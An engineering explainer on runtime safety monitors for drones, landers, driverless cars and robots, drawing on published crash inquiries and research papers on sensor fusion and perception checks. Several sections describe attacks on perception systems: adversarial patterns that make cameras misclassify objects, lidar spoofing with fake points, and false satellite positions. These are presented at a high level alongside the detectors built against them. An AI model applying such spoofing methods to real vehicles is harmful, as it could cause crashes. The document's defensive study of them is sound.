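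Suppose the landing drone has three sources for its height above the ground. The laser gives 11.7–12.3 m, the barometer gives 8–11 m, and an estimate from the inertial unit and the satellite receiver gives 8–10 m. At most one source is faulty, so the true height must lie in at least two of these intervals. The monitor finds the heights that meet this condition by sorting the six endpoints and moving up through them, counting how many intervals contain each height. The count is two from 8 to 10 m, where the barometer and the estimate overlap. It is one between 10 and 11 m, zero between 11 and 11.7 m, and one again from 11.7 to 12.3 m.

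Only heights from 8 to 10 m lie in two intervals, so that range is the result. The laser's interval is entirely outside that range, so the laser is the suspect.

| Sources | Laser interval | Result with at most one fault | Suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser, barometer and estimate | 11.7–12.3 m | 8–10 m | Laser |
| Laser, barometer and estimate | 10.7–11.3 m | 8–11 m | None identified |
| Laser and barometer only | 11.7–12.3 m | 8–12.3 m | None identified |

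In the second row, the laser reads 1 m less. It still disagrees with the estimate, but the barometer now overlaps with both, so the monitor cannot determine whether the laser or the estimate is wrong. The result has to cover both possibilities.

In the third row, the drone has no inertial and satellite estimate. The laser and barometer intervals don't overlap, so the monitor detects a fault but can't tell which instrument is wrong. The method always returns a single interval, so the result runs from the bottom of the lower interval to the top of the higher one, including heights between 11 and 11.7 m that are in neither interval.

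The laser in the first row is only suspected of being faulty, because the proof assumes that all three sources describe the same height. If the drone is 9 m above the lawn and passes over a pit 3 m deep, the laser correctly measures 12 m to the bottom. The other two sources outvote it because the monitor converted their readings using the lawn's elevation.

Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, points out that the result can also jump when a reading changes only slightly. As the laser reading falls, the result stays at 8–10 m until the laser's interval touches the barometer's at 11 m, then jumps to 8–11 m. A controller that uses the result could respond with a sudden movement. Rushby prefers an alternative by Schmid and Schossmaier, which takes the second-highest lower limit and the second-lowest upper limit when one sensor may be faulty. This gives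 8–11 m in both of the first two rows, which is less precise in the first row but avoids the jump.

Both methods can also give a wide result when a faulty sensor reports a very wide interval. Suppose the laser gives 9.8–10.4 m and the estimate gives 8–10 m, both correctly, while a broken barometer gives 0–50 m. Every height from 8 to 10.4 m lies in at least two intervals, so Marzullo's result is wider than the interval of either working source. Marzullo proves that if fewer than a third of the sensors are faulty, the result is no wider than the widest interval from a working sensor. Tolerating one such fault therefore takes four sensors.

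A monitor that works with intervals also has to decide how to apply a limit when only part of an interval breaks it. In Marzullo's example of a chemical vessel, the relief valve should open if any pressure in the interval is above the maximum. This prevents an explosion, though the valve will sometimes open unnecessarily. But if the program may add a catalyst only above a minimum pressure, every pressure in the interval has to be above that minimum. Similarly, a drone whose height is somewhere between 8 and 11 m should follow a speed limit that applies below 10 m, because it may be below that height.

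### Integrity checks with surplus satellites

Satellite receivers apply the same reasoning to the satellites they use. A receiver measures its distance to each satellite, but its own clock is slightly off, which shifts all the distances by the same amount. It therefore needs four satellites to calculate four unknowns, three for position and one for the clock error. Any additional satellites allow it to check the result, a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM).

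With four satellites, the receiver can normally find a position that fits all four distances, even if one is wrong. With five, a large error in one distance usually means that no position fits them all, so the receiver detects a fault. But whichever satellite it then leaves out, it can find a position that fits the other four distances, so it can't identify the faulty satellite.

With six satellites, the receiver can leave out one at a time and check whether the measurements from the other five agree. If one satellite is faulty, five of the six groups include it, and only the group without it agrees. The National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) gives the same numbers, but says only that identification "may be possible" with six satellites. Satellites in unfavourable positions provide a weaker check on each other, which is one reason for caution.

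The number of satellites needed follows the same pattern as the number of barometers. Height is one unknown, so two sensors can detect a single fault and three can identify it. A satellite position fix has four unknowns, so detecting a fault takes five satellites and identifying it takes six. A sensor of another kind can replace one satellite. According to an FAA briefing (2009), a receiver that also uses a barometric altimeter needs only four satellites to detect a fault and five to exclude a faulty satellite.

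Engineers are developing a successor, advanced RAIM (ARAIM), that uses two signal frequencies and satellites from several navigation systems, such as GPS and Europe's Galileo. More satellites give the receiver more ways to check each one. By 2023, six groups had programmed the reference algorithm, according to *Implementation of the Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm* (2023). For certain landing approaches, the ARAIM TSG's *ARAIM milestone 2 report* requires the system to warn the pilot of dangerously misleading information within six seconds.

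### Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R

Two spacecraft crashed after their software detected a disagreement between sources and responded to it wrongly. In both cases, the instrument that measured the distance to the ground was working.

Schiaparelli was a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander that reached Mars on 19 October 2016. A radar measured its distance to the ground, and an inertial unit measured its rotation. The software tracked which way the lander was pointing by adding the measured rotation to a known starting orientation.

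*ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the published version of the official inquiry, reports that when the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its inertial unit could measure, and the unit set a warning flag. While the flag was set, the software calculated orientation as if the lander were turning in one direction at the maximum measurable rate, although it was swinging back and forth. This lasted about one second, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). By the end, the estimated orientation was wrong by about 165°, as if the lander were almost upside down.

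The radar came on about a minute after the parachute opened. To compare it with the inertial unit, the software used the lander's estimated orientation to convert distances along the radar's beams to a height. For a beam along the lander's axis, this means multiplying the distance by the cosine of the tilt. At the estimated tilt of 165°, the cosine is about −0.97, so a distance of 5 km would become a height of −4.8 km. The radar height therefore didn't match the inertial unit's, and the comparison failed for more than five seconds.

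The designers had expected only radar faults to cause such a disagreement. But the lander could not land without the radar, so after the time limit the software used the radar readings anyway. It still converted them with the wrong orientation, and nothing checked whether the resulting height was possible. Because the height was negative, the software released the parachute and switched off the braking thrusters after only three seconds. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at roughly 150 m/s.

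A threshold check could have exposed the error by rejecting any negative height, and a temporal check could have exposed it by rejecting a change from 3.7 km to a negative value within a second. The inquiry recommended both checks. The radar also provided direct evidence against the estimated orientation, because it would not have received echoes from the ground if the lander had been upside down. The inquiry board believed the lander might still have landed if it had used the radar to work out its tilt.

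The failed comparison was only one of the causes. The engineers had also underestimated how violently the lander would swing under its parachute, and they expected the inertial unit's warning flag to last only 15 milliseconds. If it had lasted only that long, the landing would probably have succeeded.

Hakuto-R Mission 1, a lunar lander built by the Japanese company ispace, crashed on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. It measured its height with a laser rangefinder and also estimated it from an inertial unit. According to SpaceNews, the two heights had converged during the descent. The lander then crossed the rim of the Atlas crater, where the ground drops by about 3 km, and the height measured by the laser rose by the same amount.

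The software treated this jump as a sensor fault and ignored the laser from then on, according to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023). When the estimated height reached zero, the lander was still about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending at about 1 m/s until it ran out of fuel, then fell and hit the ground at more than 100 m/s. The crater rim explains about 3 km of that 5 km error. The rest may have come from drift in the inertial estimate, which the laser was no longer correcting.

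ispace had included the rejection rule deliberately. Its chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, said that the purpose was "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". The rule would have been more reasonable at the original landing site, a plain with few craters. But ispace changed the site after completing a major design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain along the new route.

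Neither keeping nor dropping a sensor that disagrees with another works as a general rule. Schiaparelli's software kept using its radar, and the lander crashed because the conversion between instruments was wrong. Hakuto-R's software stopped using its laser, but would probably have had the right height if it had kept using it. A disagreement can come from either instrument, from the conversion between them, or from an assumption that links them, such as flat ground. The monitor needs further evidence to find the cause. Schiaparelli's radar echoes could have provided it. On Hakuto-R, a terrain map would have shown that the measured height should jump at the crater rim.

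### Acting safely without finding the culprit

If a monitor can't identify the faulty source, it can still choose an action that is safe whichever source is right. This is difficult for a lander, which has limited fuel and has to come down eventually, but a factory robot can usually do it by stopping.

In *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities* (2024), Balakrishnan, Bernard and colleagues presented a framework for comparing sensors and tested it in a simulated factory where people walk among fixed robot arms, each surrounded by a virtual fence. One system locates workers using radio tags they wear, and another uses cameras and a neural network. The monitor considers the two locations consistent only if they have stayed within 0.05 m of each other throughout the last half-second, so the rule is both a cross-sensor and a temporal check.

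The robots work normally while the locations are consistent. If the locations become inconsistent, the monitor goes back to the last consistent location instead of choosing between the new ones or averaging them. It assumes that the worker could have walked from there in any direction at top speed. Suppose this speed is 2 m/s and the last consistent location was 4 m from a robot's fence. After one second, the worker could be anywhere within 2 m of that location, so the robot can keep working. After two seconds, the worker could have reached the fence, so the robot has to stop.

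The monitor therefore never has to identify the faulty system. But the area where the worker might be keeps growing until the two systems agree again, so a lasting fault in either one would eventually stop every robot the worker could reach on foot.

The method also assumes that the last consistent location was right. To test this, Balakrishnan and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of 60 seconds with five workers and five robots. Whenever the two systems were consistent, the observed location had to have been within 0.8 m of the true one over the last half-second. They scored each run by how badly it violated this rule, with negative scores for runs that satisfied it. They then applied conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past scores to limit what a new score is likely to be.

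If a new run comes from the same conditions as the 1,000 earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the 951st-lowest earlier score. That score was −0.098, so a new run has at least a 95% chance of satisfying the rule. The errors do not have to be Gaussian for this to hold.

This result is useful evidence that when the two systems agree, the location is usually roughly right, but it falls far short of a safety guarantee. A 95% probability still allows one run in twenty to break the rule, and with an error of 0.8 m, the monitor could report a fenced area as clear while a worker is inside it. The result also applies only to conditions like those in the simulation, where the radio tags' errors were Gaussian. In a real factory, metal surfaces can reflect the radio signals and cause larger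 errors that last longer.

The paper also does not report how often the robots stopped unnecessarily, and such stops could be a problem with so tight a tolerance. The cameras update a worker's location every 0.2 seconds and the tags every 0.02 seconds. A worker walking at 1.5 m/s moves 0.3 m between camera readings, six times the tolerance. If the monitor kept the last camera location until the next one arrived, it would find the two sensors inconsistent for almost every walking worker. Estimating the worker's movement between camera readings would avoid this, but the estimate would have to be accurate to within a few centimetres.

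## How are these checks applied to cameras, lidar and learned perception?

Each sensor in the last section gave a number, such as a height, that a monitor could compare with another number. Driverless cars and many robots depend instead on cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of three-dimensional points. Neural networks turn these data into a list of objects, each with a class (such as car or pedestrian), a position and a size. A monitor can apply the same three kinds of check to this list, but engineers first have to work out what to expect of a correct list.

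### Why pixels and confidence scores make poor limits

A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains about 6.2 million brightness values, and any value from 0 to 255 is normal. A threshold check can catch a black frame or a lidar scan with too few points, but not a missed pedestrian, because pedestrians vary in brightness and distance and no single value shows that one is there.

Most detectors also give each object a confidence score between 0 and 1. A monitor could put a limit on this score, but the score comes from the same network that may be wrong. A common method turns the network's raw score for each class into a positive number and scales these numbers so that they add up to one. If the raw scores are 4 for car, 1 for bicycle and 0 for pedestrian, the confidence in "car" is e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 94%. The calculation only compares the classes that the network was trained on, so an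 object outside those classes can also get 94% for "car".

A confidence threshold cannot catch an object that the network misses, because that object has no score. In *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2021) ran the open-source driving software Apollo Auto in a simulator with an overturned truck blocking the lane, a scene based on a 2020 Tesla crash in Taiwan. In 14 of 20 runs, Apollo failed to detect the truck and the car crashed.

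### How real objects behave

Monitors for perception rely on regularities in the physical world instead. Each regularity has harmless exceptions, which cause false alarms if the check doesn't allow for them.

| Regularity | Typical rule | Error it can catch | Harmless exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects persist | A car in frames 1 and 3 should also be in frame 2 | The network misses the car for one frame | A lorry briefly hides the car |
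| Objects move plausibly | A pedestrian may not move 5 m in a tenth of a second | A false detection | The software swaps two pedestrians who cross paths |
| Objects keep their class | An object may not change from vehicle to bicycle and back | The network cannot recognise the object | A cyclist gets off and walks |
| Objects appear to every sensor that covers them | A lidar object in the camera's field of view needs a matching camera object | The camera network misses a truck | A post blocks the camera's view |

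The first three rules require a track, which links the detections of one object over time. The software predicts where each object should be in the next frame and looks for a detection nearby. An object moving at no more than 15 m/s, for example, must be within 1.5 m of its last position a tenth of a second later. Matching by position keeps the track intact when the object's assigned class changes. Software that starts a new track whenever the class changes loses the object's history, as happened before a fatal crash in 2018.

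### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reconstructed the car's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 m away and travelling at 44 mph (20 m/s). The software classified her as a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds, the lidar detected her and the classification changed to "other". It changed back to "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds, then alternated between the two several times before changing to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds. The software never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

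The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it treated her as a new, stationary object. When her class stayed the same for long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane next to the car's, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. Neither prediction had her crossing in front of the car.

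The software predicted only 1.2 seconds before impact that she would be fully in the car's path, with no room left to steer around her. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was concerned about false alarms. The car began to slow 0.2 seconds before impact and hit her at 39 mph.

A temporal check on the class could have raised an alarm much earlier. The class assigned to Herzberg changed 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact, so a monitor that raises an alarm when an object changes class twice within two seconds would have done so at the second change. With the earlier values for a dry road (a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s²), a car at 20 m/s needs about 43 m to stop. It covers that distance in 2.2 seconds at full speed, so the alarm would have left two seconds to spare.

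A check on the track would have given more specific information. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s moves 1.4 m sideways between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds, so the prediction of a stationary object was already wrong by more than a metre. Projecting that movement forward would have placed her in the car's lane at about the time the car arrived.

These calculations show that there was enough time, but not that the rules would have been practical. If the software also changed the class of many harmless roadside objects, the car would have braked constantly. The software was only part of the cause. The NTSB named the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and listed the company's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors.

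### Checking class and movement

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, turned such regularities into short programs that check a network's output. One assertion detects flickering, in which an object appears, disappears and reappears within a short time. Another projects the boxes around objects detected by lidar onto the camera image and checks that they overlap the boxes from the camera.

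When the researchers inspected samples of the flagged outputs, at least 88% contained real errors. Some of these errors had high confidence scores, so a limit on confidence would have missed them. However, these inspections didn't measure how many errors the assertions missed. A flicker check can only find a missed object if the network detects it again later. If the network detects a car in frames 1, 2 and 4, the check can find the gap in frame 3 when it reaches frame 4, but it can't find a truck that the network never detects.

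An attacker can also make the camera network consistently misclassify an object, for example with a printed pattern that makes a car look like a person. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, a monitor designed to detect such attacks. A second neural network receives only the movement and changing shape of the object's bounding box over several frames, and predicts the object's class from them. If the two networks' classes differ, the monitor raises an alarm.

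PercepGuard also uses the car's own speed, because a parked car and an oncoming one can look similar from a moving camera. In the researchers' tests, it detected 99% of attacks designed to evade it, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also detected 96% of attacks that used patterns displayed or projected in the real world. These are good results against attacks that cause an object to be misclassified, but the method needs an object to track, so it doesn't help if an attack prevents the object from being detected at all.

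### Fake objects in lidar data

An attacker can also fire laser pulses at a lidar sensor so that it measures points where there is nothing. Researchers have used up to 200 such points to make detection networks report a car that does not exist. The fake car may have a normal shape and position, but there are no earlier detections of it when it first appears.

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) applies this idea in a monitor called 3D-TC2. One neural network uses the previous 20 scans to predict the next one as a map seen from above, divided into small cells with labels such as vehicle, pedestrian or background. A separate network detects objects in the actual scan. The monitor places each detected box on the predicted map and finds the most common label inside it. If the detector reports a car but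 the most common label is background, the monitor raises an alarm.

The researchers inserted a fake object about 8 m in front of the car in each of 362 recorded scans. The detection network PointPillars accepted 353 of the fake cars, and 3D-TC2 caught 348 of those, or 98.6%. It caught only 57% of the fake pedestrians, and 47% with another detection network, SECOND. Pedestrians are harder to check because they cover few cells and the prediction network often mislabels them.

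The cyclist results show why a detection rate means little on its own. With PointPillars, 3D-TC2 caught 95% of the fake cyclists. But in normal driving, only about 1% of the cells inside nearby cyclist boxes had the right label, so the monitor would have flagged almost every cyclist PointPillars detected near the car, real or fake.

Two years later, in *ADoPT*, Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023) retested 3D-TC2 and an older method, CARLO, which looks for objects that are inconsistent with what a laser beam can reach. They reused the attack data from the 3D-TC2 experiment, so 3D-TC2's detection rates are unchanged. They added the share of normal scans that cause a false alarm.

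| Method | False alarms | Fake cars caught | Fake cyclists caught | Fake pedestrians caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47% | 48% | 49% | 48% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 21% | 99% | 95% | 57% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 20% | 98% | 46% | 48% |
| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97% | 98% | 95% |

You et al. had quoted a 94.5% detection rate for CARLO. In the retest, it raised an alarm about equally often with and without an attack, so an alarm was almost no evidence of an attack.

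Cho and colleagues' method, ADoPT, does not use an object detector. It estimates how the points in the last ten scans have moved, shifts them to where they should be now and merges them with the new scan. It then groups nearby points into clusters. Because a fake object's clusters lack the old points found in a real object's, the monitor removes every cluster with old points and measures what remains. This measure averaged 4.3 for normal scans and 35.3 for attacked scans, and the alarm threshold was 15.

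ADoPT clearly does better on small objects, but its figures are probably optimistic. Cho and colleagues chose different clustering settings for attacks with many points and attacks with few, apparently on the same data they used for the final test. On the road, the type of attack isn't known in advance. Even a false-alarm rate of 4.5% would mean 27 false alarms a minute at ten scans a second, although many would probably come in bursts.

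ADoPT was also too slow. It took 2.1 seconds to check a scan, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 32 m, more than the 26 m it needs to stop on a dry road. A coarser version took 0.7 seconds but kept only about 87% of the original accuracy.

Both experiments used fake objects that appeared in a single scan. If an attacker keeps the object in place, earlier scans will soon contain it too. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting the fake points from each scan before checking the next one. At ten scans a second, however, about 20 more scans would arrive before ADoPT finished checking the first.

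Deleting objects is also dangerous, because a child who runs out from behind a parked van has no history either. You et al. recommend that the car still avoid a collision when the monitor may be wrong. This protects the child but still lets an attacker make the car brake.

### Comparing two object lists

Comparing camera and lidar detections requires no history, so it can reveal an object that one sensor has missed from the start. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that compares the two sensors' object lists within a region around the car, set by the car's speed and steering angle. The monitor ignores objects outside this region, which prevents alarms about a distant pedestrian whom only one sensor can detect.

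Inside the region, two detections match if their class, distance, width and height differ by less than set limits. The sensors produce data at different rates, so the monitor waits a limited time for a match for each object. If none appears in that time, the monitor reports an inconsistency.

The researchers tested the monitor on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car in three scenes. When only the lidar camera detected a wooden dummy, the monitor raised an alarm if the dummy was inside the region but not if it was outside. When both sensors detected a traffic light, the monitor correctly found their detections consistent. This shows that the program works as intended, but three static scenes aren't enough to estimate an error rate.

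The monitor also treats two empty lists as consistent, so it raises no alarm about an object that both networks miss, including one an attacker designed to deceive both camera and lidar. In the experiment, both sensors used the same type of detection network, which makes shared mistakes more likely. The distances in both lists also appear to come from the lidar camera. If so, an error in those distances would have affected both lists and might have gone unnoticed.

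### Finding the faulty module

If the lidar detector reports a truck and the camera detector does not, the monitor has to determine which is right. Antonante and colleagues extended the voting rule for identical sensors to modules with different outputs, such as a camera detector, a lidar detector and the software that merges their results. In their model, modules test each other, and a working module always gives a correct test result, while a faulty one may give any result.

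With n modules, the monitor can identify every combination of up to f faulty ones if and only if three conditions hold:

- There are at least 2f + 1 modules.
- At least f other modules test each module.
- For every whole number p from 0 to f − 1, any group of n − 2f + p modules tests more than p modules outside the group.

With four modules, the first condition allows at most f = 1, and the third condition then requires any two modules to test at least one of the other two. Suppose modules A and B test neither C nor D. If C and D each report the other as faulty, nobody can tell which one is right.

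Antonante and colleagues also added tests over time. They count each module once per time step, so four modules over two steps become eight nodes. The tests check that objects in one step match those in the next, within each module and between modules. For Apollo's camera, lidar, radar and merged object list, adding these tests raised the number of identifiable faults from one to two.

The improvement is smaller than it sounds because a camera that fails in both steps counts as two faults, so the larger number still covers only one module with a lasting fault. In the truck scene, the camera's miss also made the merged list wrong. If both errors last for two steps, they count as four faults, and the monitor is no longer guaranteed to identify them.

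Detecting that something is wrong is easier. The researchers' monitor, PerSyS, raises a high-severity alarm when modules disagree about an object in the car's own lane. These alarms came, on average, 3.7 to 4.2 seconds before impact. Even at 45 mph, the top speed in the experiments, the car would need only about 2.2 seconds' warning to stop on a dry road.

At noon in clear weather without traffic, all high-severity alarms were correct. In rain, 8.5% were false, because Apollo sometimes detected the wet road as an obstacle. Antonante and colleagues conclude that PerSyS would have prevented nearly all of the accidents. But the published shares of correct and false alarms add to 100% in every scene, so they seem to be shares of all high-severity alarms. If so, they do not show how often PerSyS failed to raise an alarm before a crash.

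In another test, the researchers fed false satellite positions to Apollo for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at a time. PerSyS detected the fault every time, but identified the faulty modules in only 46% of cases with tests over time, and in none without them. The false positions also corrupted the merged position estimate, so there were two faults in a system that could identify only one. Antonante and colleagues suggest adding an independent source, such as an estimate of the car's motion from camera images.

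### Rules over learned representations

All of these methods need a network that recognises the relevant objects. For example, a monitor for a robot arm may have to check whether the gripper is holding a cup, and there may be no detector for that. Two papers from May 2026 address such problems in different ways.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lets engineers define a condition with example images. An encoder, a neural network trained on many images, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings of similar scenes are usually close together. The condition "the gripper is empty" is true if the current image's embedding is at most a distance ε from the nearest example's embedding.

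Engineers can then combine such conditions with "always", "eventually" and "until", as in signal temporal logic. In one case from the paper, the gripper should always be empty and ε is 0.409. Over four frames, the distances to the nearest example are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Subtracting these from ε gives margins of 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018. The lowest margin is negative, so the robot has broken the rule in the last frame, where the gripper has closed around an object.

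The choice of ε determines which errors the monitor makes. The researchers set it using recordings in which they know when the condition is true. For each recording, they find the largest distance at which the condition is true, since a smaller ε would miss that moment. They then apply conformal prediction, the method Balakrishnan and colleagues used for the factory. With 40 recordings and a target of 90%, ε is the 37th-smallest of these distances. In a new recording, the monitor then has at least a 90% chance of recognising the condition at every moment when it is true.

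This guarantee assumes that the new recording comes from the same circumstances as the old ones. It also covers only a single condition and one kind of error. That suits a rule such as "never come near the obstacle", because the monitor will rarely miss when the robot gets too close. It does not suit "reach the goal", because a large ε can make the monitor report success too early. In a simulated driving task, the car had not reached its goal in 21% of the frames in which the monitor reported that it had.

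In another test, on recordings of real robot arms, the method had an average F1 score of 0.81 across five tasks with several phases. F1 combines the share of the monitor's reports that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small 2024 model that answers questions about images, scored 0.39, but this is weak evidence of how newer models would compare.

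In another test with 15 recordings, the monitor had to recognise when the gripper had released an object. It found every such moment, but only 16% of its reports were correct, because an open gripper looks much the same before and after it has held something. It still got the order of grasping and releasing right in all recordings, but this is weak evidence because the figures imply that it reported a release in almost every frame, and every recording contained a grasp followed by a release. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well when different situations have similar embeddings.

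### Certified rules from images

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that uses images to estimate robustness, the degree to which a system satisfies a rule about the past, such as "the road ahead has been clear for the last five steps". The method starts from a fixed set of simple rules. A neural network estimates the robustness of each one, and the monitor subtracts a safety margin to get a lower bound. If the bound is zero or higher, the monitor certifies the rule as satisfied. Otherwise, it returns "uncertain".

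Engineers can then combine the simple rules with "and" and "or" without retraining the network. Suppose the estimates are 1.2 m for the road ahead and 0.8 m for the left side. With a margin of 0.5 m, the lower bounds are 0.7 m and 0.3 m. For "both are clear", the monitor takes the minimum, 0.3 m, and certifies the rule. If neither bound is too high, their minimum can't be too high either, so one margin can cover every combination.

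The researchers set the margin using recordings in which they know the true positions of all road users. They offer two guarantees, each with a probability of at least 90% in a new recording. The weaker one applies at a randomly chosen moment and the stronger one at every moment, so the stronger one needs a margin that covers the largest error in the whole recording. Both assume that the new recording comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones.

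The researchers tested this on 8.8-second recordings of traffic data from Waymo, a driverless car company, using 1,066 to set the margins and 567 for the test. The images were small overhead views generated from the traffic data, not camera footage, so the test leaves out much of what makes real images hard to interpret, such as glare, darkness and objects that hide each other.

The weaker guarantee held for every rule in the test, but a monitor can meet it and still make many dangerous errors. One safety rule was satisfied 96% of the time. Of the two monitors tested, the one with the smaller margin certified that this rule was satisfied in 85% of all time steps, and 98.5% of these certificates were correct. But the wrong certificates covered 32% of the steps in which the rule was broken. Because such steps were rare, these errors occurred in only 1.3% of all steps, well within the 10% that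 the guarantee allows.

With the stronger guarantee, neither monitor certified an unsafe step in the test. But under that guarantee, the same monitor certified this rule in only 52% of steps. It certified another rule in just 4% of steps, although that rule was satisfied 62% of the time. A car that switched to its fallback at every "uncertain" verdict would hardly ever drive normally.

The way the monitor handles time also affects the margin. One version estimates only the current situation and stores its estimates to judge the past. This is easier to learn, but the result for a rule about the last 17 steps is unreliable if any of the 17 estimates is too far off, so the margin has to grow. The other version directly estimates the result for the whole period. In a simulated crossing with pedestrians, the margin for a 17-step rule was 2.25 with stored estimates and 0.56 with a direct estimate.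 For a rule about the last two steps, storing estimates gave the smaller margin, 0.21 compared with 0.33.

Fog, a new camera or a different city can make the network's errors larger than they were in the recordings, and the 90% guarantee then no longer applies. Hoxha and colleagues point to more robust versions of conformal prediction for such changes. Engineers could also set a new margin from recordings made under the new conditions, but they would need the true position of every object in those recordings.

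## Can the same checks judge the actions that a learned controller chooses?

A robot can perceive its surroundings correctly and still act badly. Many newer robots use a learned controller, or policy, which is a neural network that turns camera images and joint positions into movement commands. Engineers often train the network by imitation learning, which teaches it to copy recorded human demonstrations. Its behaviour can become unpredictable in situations that differ from those demonstrations.

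Limits on single commands catch few of the failures that a learned controller's actions cause. Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf and may move its gripper at up to 0.2 m/s. If the gripper repeatedly moves 2 cm left and 2 cm right at 0.1 m/s, it obeys the limit but never reaches the shelf. If it carries the cup smoothly past the edge of the shelf and lets go, the cup breaks even though every command was within the limit.

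### Did the action have its intended effect?

The simplest check on actions compares what the controller commanded with what the machine then did. One example is the rule that a drone's altitude must increase within three seconds of a climb command. For a robot arm, the monitor can multiply the commanded speed by the time and compare the result with the distance the joint sensors measure. A command of 0.1 m/s for half a second should move the gripper 5 cm. If the sensors measure only 1 cm, the residual is 4 cm, and the arm has probably hit something or a motor has failed.

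The allowance has to cover normal lag. If the arm takes 0.1 seconds to reach the commanded speed, it falls about half a centimetre short even when it works properly. A similar check works for grippers. Fingers that close on a cup 7 cm wide should stop 7 cm apart, so if they close completely, the cup isn't between them.

These checks test whether the machine carried out a command, but not whether the command made sense. The arm that drops the cup beside the shelf passes them because it moved as commanded. To judge the choice of action, a monitor has to compare the action with something else, such as the policy's earlier predictions, a description of the task, the policy's stated reasons, or rules that people wrote in advance.

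### Comparing successive predictions

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a monitor for policies that predict several actions at a time. In the standard setting, the policy predicts the next 16 actions, the robot carries out the first eight, and the policy then predicts another 16. The last eight actions of one prediction therefore cover the same moments as the first eight of the next. If the robot is following a steady plan, these two sets of actions should be similar.

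Comparing only one predicted sequence with the next would cause false alarms, because these policies choose at random among actions that would all work. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle 10 cm to the left or 10 cm to the right, and the policy chooses each side half the time. Until the robot has committed to a side, two successive predictions differ by 20 cm half the time, although nothing has gone wrong.

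Sentinel draws many action sequences from the policy at each step and measures the statistical distance between the sequences from consecutive steps. If half go left and half go right at both steps, the distance is close to zero. If nine in ten go left at one step and nine in ten go right at the next, the distance is large.

The monitor adds up these distances during the run and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit. Like the cumulative sum used on sensor residuals, this can reveal small but persistent problems, such as jitter. But the monitor subtracts no allowance to bring the sum back towards zero, so the sum also grows during successful runs. The researchers set the limit at the 95th percentile of the final sums from 50 successful runs of each simulated task. A successful run that takes much longer than those 50 could cause a false alarm.

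Because the sum never falls, if it exceeds the limit at any point in a run, it also ends above it. The researchers can therefore apply conformal prediction to the final sums alone, which keeps false alarms to about 5% of successful runs under the same conditions. They had only ten successful runs for the real robot, so even a limit equal to the highest of the ten sums would guarantee only that false alarms occur in at most one in 11 successful runs.

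### Steady action without progress

A policy can also fail while its successive predictions agree, for example by putting a cover down next to the object it should cover. The sum then stays small, so Sentinel also sends video of the robot to a vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about images. The prompt describes the task and gives the elapsed time and the time limit. The model assesses the robot's progress step by step and ends with "ok" or "failure". The robot stops if either detector raises an alarm.

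The vision-language model is slow, with GPT-4o taking 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a lack of progress is usually less urgent than erratic movement, which can knock things over.

The researchers tested Sentinel on three simulated tasks and one real one. In simulation, a robot pushed a T-shaped block to a target, and pairs of mobile robots closed the lids of a box or covered an object. The real robot pushed a chair. To provoke failures, they used object sizes or positions that were not in the demonstrations. The table gives the share of failed runs that each detector caught, followed by the share of successful runs in which it raised a false alarm.

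| Task and main type of failure | Prediction check | Vision-language model | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, erratic | 99% / 6% | 77% / 9% | 100% / 13% |
| Closing a box, no progress | 65% / 3% | 88% / 11% | 96% / 14% |
| Covering an object, no progress | 12% / 7% | 85% / 7% | 88% / 11% |
| Pushing a real chair | 80% / 10% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 10% |

The second row shows why combining the detectors helps. The prediction check missed 35% of the failures and the vision-language model missed 12%. If their misses were independent, about 4% of failures would get past both, which matches the result. However, the false alarms from the two detectors also add up.

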